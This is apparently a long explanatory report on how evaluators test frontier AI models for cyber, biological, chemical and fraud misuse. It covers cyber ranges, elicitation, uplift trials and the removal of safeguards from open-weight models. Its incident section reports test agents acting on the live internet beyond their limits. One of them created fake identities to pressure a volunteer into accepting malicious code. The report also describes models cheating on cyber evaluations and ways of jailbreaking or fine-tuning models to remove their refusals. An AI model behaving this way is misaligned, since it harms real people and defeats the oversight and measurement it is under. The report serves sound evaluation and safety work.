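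In July 2026, the most capable models reached the top milestone for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 100% for the company's new model. If this figure is right, ExploitBench stopped distinguishing between the strongest models within about six weeks. It can still show how far behind weaker models are, including open-weight ones.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known browser flaws, not whether it can find new ones. Browser makers normally fix flaws once they know about them, so even a model with a perfect score might not be able to break into an up-to-date browser. An attacker using a known flaw needs a victim who hasn't installed the fix, which may well be true of a hospital with old computers. The flaws are also public, so some models may have been trained on discussions of them.

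### Bringing out a model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on **elicitation**, the evaluators' effort to get good work out of it. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it software tools, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Research suggests that such methods can improve performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

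The institute has a checklist to make this work more consistent. Its researchers are supposed to choose a baseline and a method of analysis, and to run a small pilot study first. They look for egregious failures they can fix, check that the model is using its tools properly, and keep trying prompts until they run out of ones that might help. They also report methods that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them. They are also supposed to prevent data leakage, since a model that has already seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

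The token limit is one of the most important choices in a cyber test. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest narrow tasks on every attempt. When the institute removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have improved its results.

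UK AISI keeps the low limit of 2.5 million tokens for some tests so it can compare models from different years. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate their time horizons. But scores under this limit understate what a well-funded attacker could do, so someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a test with a much higher token limit.

Evaluators can also limit elicitation to imitate a weaker attacker. They might represent the hospital gang, which has no skilled programmer, by using plain prompts, a scaffold anyone can download and a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. To represent a state's hackers, they could have specialists write the prompts and build a scaffold for the task. If the model succeeds only in the second test, the gang probably can't use it for this attack yet.

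This conclusion can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because someone may publish a better scaffold that the gang can download without knowing how to build one. Tests that imitate weak attackers help describe what those attackers can do now, but tests with strong elicitation are a better guide to what they may be able to do in a year or two.

Incomplete elicitation usually makes scores too low, but scores can also be too high. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets a flag through a loophole in the exercise, its score overstates the skill the exercise was meant to measure. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of the model's actions as well as check the flag.

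### What the ranges leave out

"The Last Ones" is easier than many real networks in three ways. It has no security staff or defensive software to stop an attack. It doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Its designers also built in a route from the first step to the last, which a real network might not have.

UK AISI addressed some of these differences in a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network separates office work, administration and research, and has automated protection on its computers. The goal was to gain administrative control of the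 research systems, and the designers didn't plant a route to it.

In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by a technical fault. These results imply true success rates above about 70%. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

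The setup raises bigger doubts. Because of a configuration error, the models started with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. The evaluators had also switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. Most importantly, there was no security team, human or AI, to watch for intrusions and respond to them.

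A range without a security team tests what these models do best and leaves out avoiding detection, which seems to be a relative weakness. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular scored the model on separate skills. It got 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% for evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular also found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

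In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

A success on a range is useful evidence even though the range is unrealistic. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a success establishes a lower bound on a model's capability, because the model can do at least what it did in the test. Mythos Preview can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access, and plenty of small organisations have such networks. A threat model that assumes every ransomware gang needs a skilled hacker to spread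 through a small clinic's network is therefore out of date, at least for gangs that can obtain such a model and run it without safeguards.

To get the new probability, experts still have to estimate how much the differences between the test and a real clinic matter. Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 isn't the chance of success against a clinic, which might have no route to the patient records or might have a technician who notices something odd. The ranges also test models working alone, and the institute didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker on "Zero Energy". A gang member who could get the model past the points where it stalls might succeed more often than the model did alone.

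### Test agents that targeted real people

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps without supervision) acted against people outside the test during testing by UK AISI. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

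According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. The volunteer recognised the code as malicious and refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

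The agents' task was to solve the range, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it seem that they could solve it only by going beyond the intended limits, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of the test environment. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough.

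UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and redesign them on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing.

The institute also turned the incident into a new test by simulating similar conditions, where an agent could attack imitation open-source projects without reaching anyone real. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, did so in 29.2%. Clearer instructions about which systems were in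 scope didn't fully prevent the attacks. The institute cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

Stricter containment makes capability tests a little less realistic. UK AISI ran "Zero Energy" without internet access, so the models couldn't look anything up or download tools they lacked. A criminal running an open-weight model at home would have no reason to keep it offline.

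## How help with biological, chemical and criminal misuse is tested

Evaluators can run an entire cyberattack inside a cyber range because the attacker's tools and the target are both software. They can't let a model attempt a whole biological attack, which needs a laboratory, or a whole romance scam, which needs a real victim, so they test parts of the process and estimate the rest.

Nobody is sure which stage of a biological attack stops people. Growing a virus takes knowledge that a model can put into words, but also skills such as keeping samples uncontaminated and seeing at a glance whether cells are healthy. Scientists call these skills tacit knowledge and usually learn them by working next to someone who has them. If tacit knowledge is the bottleneck, a model could answer every written question correctly and still be little help to an attacker. Past attacks are too rare to settle the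 question. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to carry out an attack rarely have the expertise and resources.

The cheapest test is a set of written questions. Evaluators also ask models to write or correct laboratory instructions. Occasionally they test whether people with AI do better in a laboratory than people without it, which is slow and expensive but comes closest to measuring the real danger.

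### Written questions

UK AISI has a set of more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and another set in chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. It also tests troubleshooting by describing an experiment that has gone wrong and asking how to fix it. To get a human score for comparison, the institute gave the questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience.

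| Test | Experts' average score | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from text | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025, on two of the three tasks |

By December 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts on the biology questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting. These percentages are relative to the experts' scores, so a model that does 60% better than experts who score 38% scores about 61%, and one that does 90% better than experts who score 44% scores about 84%.

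The experts got most of the biology questions wrong, yet they presumably do competent laboratory work. Experts also scored poorly on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the US non-profit SecureBio. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while recent models scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A high score is good evidence that a model has knowledge a virologist would find useful. But virologists grow viruses despite scoring 22%, so the test must leave out much of what the work requires.

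Experts also write these questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), from researchers at the US company Scale AI and elsewhere, tested this by giving some novices AI models and others only the internet. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't drawing on the models' full abilities.

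CAISI has worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test, DualChem, which the company released in October 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI ran the test on about 30 models. On average they answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best got 67%. To estimate uplift from such a score, evaluators would also need to know how well a novice does without the model. Scale AI also found that models answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous, but this finding is about their safeguards rather than their knowledge of chemistry.

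### Laboratory instructions

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. UK AISI asks models to write protocols for procedures that could be used for research or to make a weapon, and has other language models grade them from one to ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential and wouldn't work. This test is stricter than asking separate questions because a single missing step can ruin an otherwise excellent protocol. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible.

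The institute also tested how well people without relevant expertise could write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those using leading AI models as for those with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This ratio alone doesn't give the share of people who succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 34% of the AI group would have. If 50% had, the figure would be about 82%. Either would be a large effect on writing a protocol, but someone would still have to obtain the materials and carry out the steps.

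Models can also help while someone is carrying out those steps. The photograph tests are the most relevant to tacit knowledge, because a novice who can't describe what has gone wrong in a dish can still take a picture of it. Before, they could get comparable advice only from somebody like a PhD student in the right laboratory.

Models with access to online databases could find the DNA sequences for a design, but they struggled to put them together in the right order. In chemistry and biology, as in cyber, a model can do well on most steps and still fail to complete the task.

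UK AISI has also done laboratory studies with novices. It reported that novices could succeed at hard tasks when they had an AI model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gave no success rates. The second finding could also reflect motivation, because keen participants may both ask the model more questions and practise more carefully.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

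Deciding at random who gets AI is a better way to find out whether it helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

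Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The three core tasks imitated the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless materials. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that doesn't cause disease. They received safety training and a short introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to use. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

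Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for much higher success rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. Outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that, with so few finishers, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase that small.

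Partial progress gives more information than the number of participants who finished. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to keep cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them.

To use more of the data, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction in success of about a quarter and an increase to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. A government could reasonably worry about the high end and ignore the low end. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced few successes, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they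 had planned.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems fair for these participants and models. But the tasks left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did each task separately instead of carrying their own work from one to the next. So the trial couldn't measure how much AI would help someone with the whole project.

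The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, funded the study along with two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board, which was consulted on the design and authorised publication. Staff from several AI companies also helped with the design and operations. These companies benefit from a finding that their models provide little help. But Hong and colleagues registered the main comparison in advance and published their analysis code, which left little room to bias that result.

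### Would newer models help more?

How much a better model would help depends on why the novices failed. More knowledge of biology wouldn't help much if they lacked manual skill, but a more accurate model could help a great deal if the models had given them bad advice.

Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggested that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. The internet group's results also suggest this, because more than half of its members learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to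 be difficult without a mentor.

On the other hand, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle a flask may teach things that are hard to learn from text. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher's reflections on the trial (METR, 2026). If access to o3 wasn't enough for novices to complete the lab work, a higher score on the same kind of test is weak evidence that access to the next model would be.

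Without running another eight-week trial, evaluators could give newer models the questions that participants asked in 2025 and check whether the advice is now correct. If it is, the bad-advice explanation predicts that new novices would do better, and a small trial of the assembly task alone could test that. The trial would also have to use the scaffolds available by then, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that scaffolds can improve a model's results in biology as they do in cyber.

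A trial that recruits only novices can't measure how much AI helps attackers with scientific training. The same review finds mixed evidence of uplift in the laboratory and suggests that the size of the effect may depend on the user's expertise. A scientist from a related field already knows how to handle samples and can recognise a bad answer, so AI could supply the knowledge they lack. In September 2026, Anthropic reported stopping several scientists whose use of its models could have contributed to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This is the company's account of its own customers and doesn't show that its models would have been decisive.

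Uplift trials go out of date quickly, as work on cyber-attacks illustrates. UK AISI commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people with limited skills carry out cyber-attacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical experience. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

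In April 2026, before RAND published the results of this trial, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network with no human help. The trial is still useful evidence about people working with the models of 2025, but it was no longer a reason for reassurance about the best models. Biology has no equivalent of the cyber range where a model can do the physical work alone, so a weak trial result is harder to overturn and may remain influential long after the models have changed.

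The RAND trial may also understate what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. Someone who had removed the model's refusals wouldn't lose time this way.

### Fraud

Fraud doesn't require a laboratory, but its outcome depends on how the victim reacts. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues, all from UK AISI, tested the help a criminal could get from AI before contacting a real person. They chose romance scams, identity theft, and scams in which someone impersonates a company's boss and tells an employee to transfer money.

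They worked with police and policy experts to divide each crime into six stages: planning, researching the target, faking an identity, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and reaching more victims. Each test conversation contained two requests per stage. The user admitted to planning a crime in some conversations and made the same requests under a pretext in others, such as preparing a presentation on security.

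The researchers ran these conversations with 14 models in various configurations, producing 20,088 evaluations. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers on two six-point scales. One measured whether the answer contained material a criminal could use, from a refusal (1) through generic information (2) and ready-to-use material (4) to a tool that does most of the work itself (6). The other measured how much the answer improved on an ordinary web search.

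Overall, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 for usable material, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2 for information. Using a pretext raised the average scores by 0.86 and 1.20 points, respectively. Standard instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards made almost no difference, although the researchers expect more skilled attempts to work better.

Two of the models were open-weight and had already been fine-tuned by other people to remove their refusals. They gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of answers, compared with 5.6% across all models. The gap was much smaller for information, where 10.7% of their answers scored 4 or more, compared with 7.5% overall. Removing the safeguards seems to have made these models more likely to write the scam without improving their information about fraud much.

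Both models were also small, with about 8 and 24 billion weights, so the study doesn't show how much help a criminal could get from a much larger open-weight model with its refusals removed. The small models' answers were still odd at times. When asked for a backstory for a fake dating profile, one model supplied it and advised the user to be authentic and honest, but the answer still scored 4 for usable material.

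These scores aren't a direct measure of uplift, because nobody tried the same tasks with only a search engine. Experts instead judged from experience what a criminal could have found that way. The requests were also fixed in advance, whereas a real fraudster would respond to a poor answer by asking for a better one. Most importantly, the study tested only text, so it doesn't cover cloned voices or AI agents that call many victims at once.

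The UK AI Security Institute is developing tests that cover other media and plans to test consumer apps built on AI models. It also analyses anonymised records of how people use AI to find attempted misuse that its experts may not have thought of.

### Classified information

Outside researchers have to base their tests on published cases and textbooks, but government scientists can draw on intelligence about failed plots and test whether a model would have helped the plotters overcome the obstacle that stopped them. They can also ask questions that would be dangerous to publish, and grade the answers against facts that outside graders aren't allowed to see.

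CAISI brings in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Their knowledge should help CAISI choose the right obstacle to ask about. It is less useful for judging whether a novice could act on the answer, and keeping the question secret does not reduce that uncertainty.

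Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes. Hong and colleagues report in their paper that they lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus after the trial had ended, though before they knew which group each participant belonged to. They explain that the original threshold was unrealistic given the materials they had supplied, and readers can decide whether they accept that. If a government made the same change in a classified trial, outside scientists wouldn't know about it.

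The US has recently made less of this work public. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI later published its joint cyber assessment with UK AISI, so the halt didn't last. But the White House's framework for testing new models, completed by August, was still confidential in September, CBS News reported. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose which companies took part.

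For open-weight models, this secrecy can undermine the purpose of the test. A developer deciding whether to publish its weights needs to know which abilities worry the government, but may never find out if it has no testing agreement. Hospitals and police forces that have to prepare for a release also can't act on results they haven't seen.

Governments can publish some details of their tests and withhold others. In biology, UK AISI published its experts' scores and the models' results but withheld the most dangerous tasks. Mai and colleagues offer the prompts, detailed grading rules and code from their fraud study to researchers whose identity they have verified. Keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training their models on them. For the most sensitive tests, a government could let independent scientists with security clearance examine the methods and publish whether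 they agree with the conclusions.

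## Testing a model whose safeguards can be removed

Both open-weight models in UK AISI's fraud study were copies from which other people had already removed the refusals. Evaluators of open-weight models have to account for such copies, because people will run many versions besides the one the developer published.

### Why the released version sets a lower bound

Suppose evaluators ask an open-weight model a hundred questions about growing viruses. It refuses 70 and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly, so it scores 24%. If it could answer the refused questions just as accurately, a copy without refusals would score 80%. The 24% score depends on both how accurately the model answers and how often it refuses, and an attacker can remove the refusals.

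Something similar happened with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, tested it on long-form questions about the stages of a biological attack. Human experts score roughly 20% on these questions. The version prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained the model not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

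The logic holds for any test. An attacker can choose among all the versions of a model that they can afford to make, and leaving the model alone is one of the choices:

**what an attacker can get = the best result from any version they can afford ≥ the result from the released version**

Removing refusals is the cheapest change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier research in which removing them took a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Some developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but the AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes. Costs are higher for the largest models.

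The hospital gang wouldn't have to do this work. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Once one skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, anyone can download it. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an unskilled attacker has only the original model with its safeguards intact.

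Further training can also add abilities. Somebody could train a model on material its developer left out, or on hacking exercises. This takes more money, data and expertise than removing refusals, and the result is harder to predict. A business can also weaken refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on ordinary data.

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a hosted service, and customers have used this to remove the models' refusals. But the company can detect the attempt and withdraw the modified model, which nobody can do with a copy on the attacker's own computer.

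The gap between the released and stripped versions also depends on the model's size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 study, compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights before and after their safeguards were removed. The difference in dangerous capabilities grew with size, presumably because small models have little dangerous knowledge to share even without refusals. Evaluators therefore can't strip a small, cheap model and assume that the effect will be the same for the largest one in its family.

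### Running GLM-5.2 on government servers

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, shows how a public body tests an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. Because CAISI sent no questions to Z.ai or any other company hosting the model, Z.ai couldn't see the questions or change the model during the test.

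CAISI used a compressed version of the model, called FP8, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This roughly halves the memory the weights need but can make a model slightly worse. CAISI chose this version because Z.ai appears to serve it to customers. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommended settings.

A model that is set up wrong can do badly on tests, and evaluators could mistake this for a lack of ability. To guard against this, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics, and got matching results. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence that the setup was right for long hacking tasks, where the scaffold and the token limit also matter.

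CAISI then tested the safeguards. For the cyber questions, it also tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and used the most effective one for each model.

| Test | What the model received | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber questions | 30 single requests with an openly harmful or unauthorised purpose | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
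| Exploit development | 10 tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Single requests, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more than the US models but fewer than other Chinese models |

The first two results seem to conflict because the single questions stated a harmful aim, while the ExploitBench tasks looked like work a security researcher might do. The hospital gang has no reason to tell the model that it wants to rob a hospital, so the second result is a better guide to how well the safeguards would work against it. With a sample of only ten tasks, zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 31%, but even at that rate the model would help with about seven requests in ten.

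The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so someone who relied on public jailbreaks might get a reply with little useful information. But removing the refusals from the weights makes jailbreaks unnecessary.

The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the detail was correct. A model that gives detailed but wrong instructions would do badly on this test of safeguards, even though those instructions might slow an attacker down.

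CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It acknowledges that people who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Removing refusals would probably make little difference for exploit development, since the model didn't refuse any of those tasks in the test, but it could matter a great deal for biology. The assessment doesn't show what the model would say if it answered every question, or how much of it would be right.

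### Comparing open and closed models

CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows which safeguards were active in each kind of test and which a real attacker would face.

| | Closed US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Model-level only | Model-level only |
| Safeguard tests | Model-level and system-level | Model-level only |
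| Attacker who is willing to modify the model | Model-level and system-level | None |

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards, so the models were on roughly equal terms, which is a sensible way to compare their hacking ability.

The comparison is less useful for judging which model would help a criminal more. CAISI's testers didn't run into the filters that a member of the public would face when using GPT-5.5, and they left in place refusals that someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 could remove. Both differences make the open-weight model look less helpful to criminals, relative to the closed ones, than it might be in practice, though the second probably has only a small effect in cyber.

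The safeguard tests represent the public's access to the closed models more accurately, since CAISI used the versions that ordinary customers get. For GLM-5.2, they represent the access of someone who runs the model without modifying it. Neither set of tests includes the combination in the table's last row. To test it, CAISI would need to repeat its capability tests on a version of GLM-5.2 without refusals. It could then report how much the scores changed, alongside what people can get from closed models with all their safeguards on.

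### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss-120b, trying to make the model as dangerous as possible through what Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed a technically skilled attacker with strong computing infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

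The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With modest adjustments, the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to improve it in biology and cyber. In biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it material that included laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes. In cyber, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises. They kept the modified models private and published only a high-level description of the training.

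Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's closed model o3 as the main point of comparison. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also tested o3 without its biology refusals, since an attacker might get around those refusals.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was usually the best open-weight model in biology, but often only by a little.

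The extra training barely improved performance on cybersecurity tasks. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and no model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and training on hacking tasks didn't fix this.

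Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but on a hospital's live network, hundreds of failed attempts could alert the staff.

In the biology tests, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the web browser, and much less came from specialist training. If this holds for other models, public testers with smaller budgets could measure much of the added risk by testing a version with no refusals and access to the web. This would be much better than testing only the released version, and it wouldn't require a million-dollar training run.

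The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people already had, but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### Who checked the attack

OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to look for ways to make its attack stronger. METR examined a draft of the method, a description of the training data, and results from applying it to o4-mini, a closed model. It then made 17 recommendations. OpenAI took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss.

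OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR rated six of the 17 as highly urgent and concluded that OpenAI had implemented five of those and partly addressed the sixth. One of the five led to the training on faulty protocols. METR had asked for this training because o3 had beaten the experts on every biology test except finding errors in protocols. If gpt-oss had beaten the experts on that test, the case for treating the model as "High" capability would have been much stronger.

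METR's review didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI would only consider recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It says this process didn't change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to explain what results would lead it to rate a model "High". It replied that it weighs many kinds of evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't reveal them. Outsiders can see that the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but without the thresholds they can't check how close either model came to "High".

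Being slightly worse than o3 is reassuring only if o3 itself was safely below the danger level, and o3 was already quite capable. Zhang, whose Tsinghua project compared developers' descriptions of attackers, points out that the best models in OpenAI's study scored within five percentage points of human experts on questions about tacit knowledge.

### How close this comes to the worst case

An attacker might do better than OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was limited, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they used simple scaffolds. They also didn't train the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have taught it things that practice and web searches couldn't.

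METR adds that OpenAI's assumptions excluded both attackers with more resources and companies with no bad intentions. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result, which criminals could then download.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that simulated attacks of this kind provide tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract. "Upper bound" is too strong, because another team might extract more. OpenAI's result is a better lower bound than a test of the released model gives. Zhang quotes a similar warning from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

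The exercise is still useful. If a well-funded attempt adds little, as in cyber, weaker attackers using similar methods probably won't do much better in the near term. If it adds a lot, the developer finds out while it can still keep the weights closed.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model's weights. A developer can instead filter that material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Removing the refusals would then reveal much less, and an attacker would have to teach the model the missing subject.

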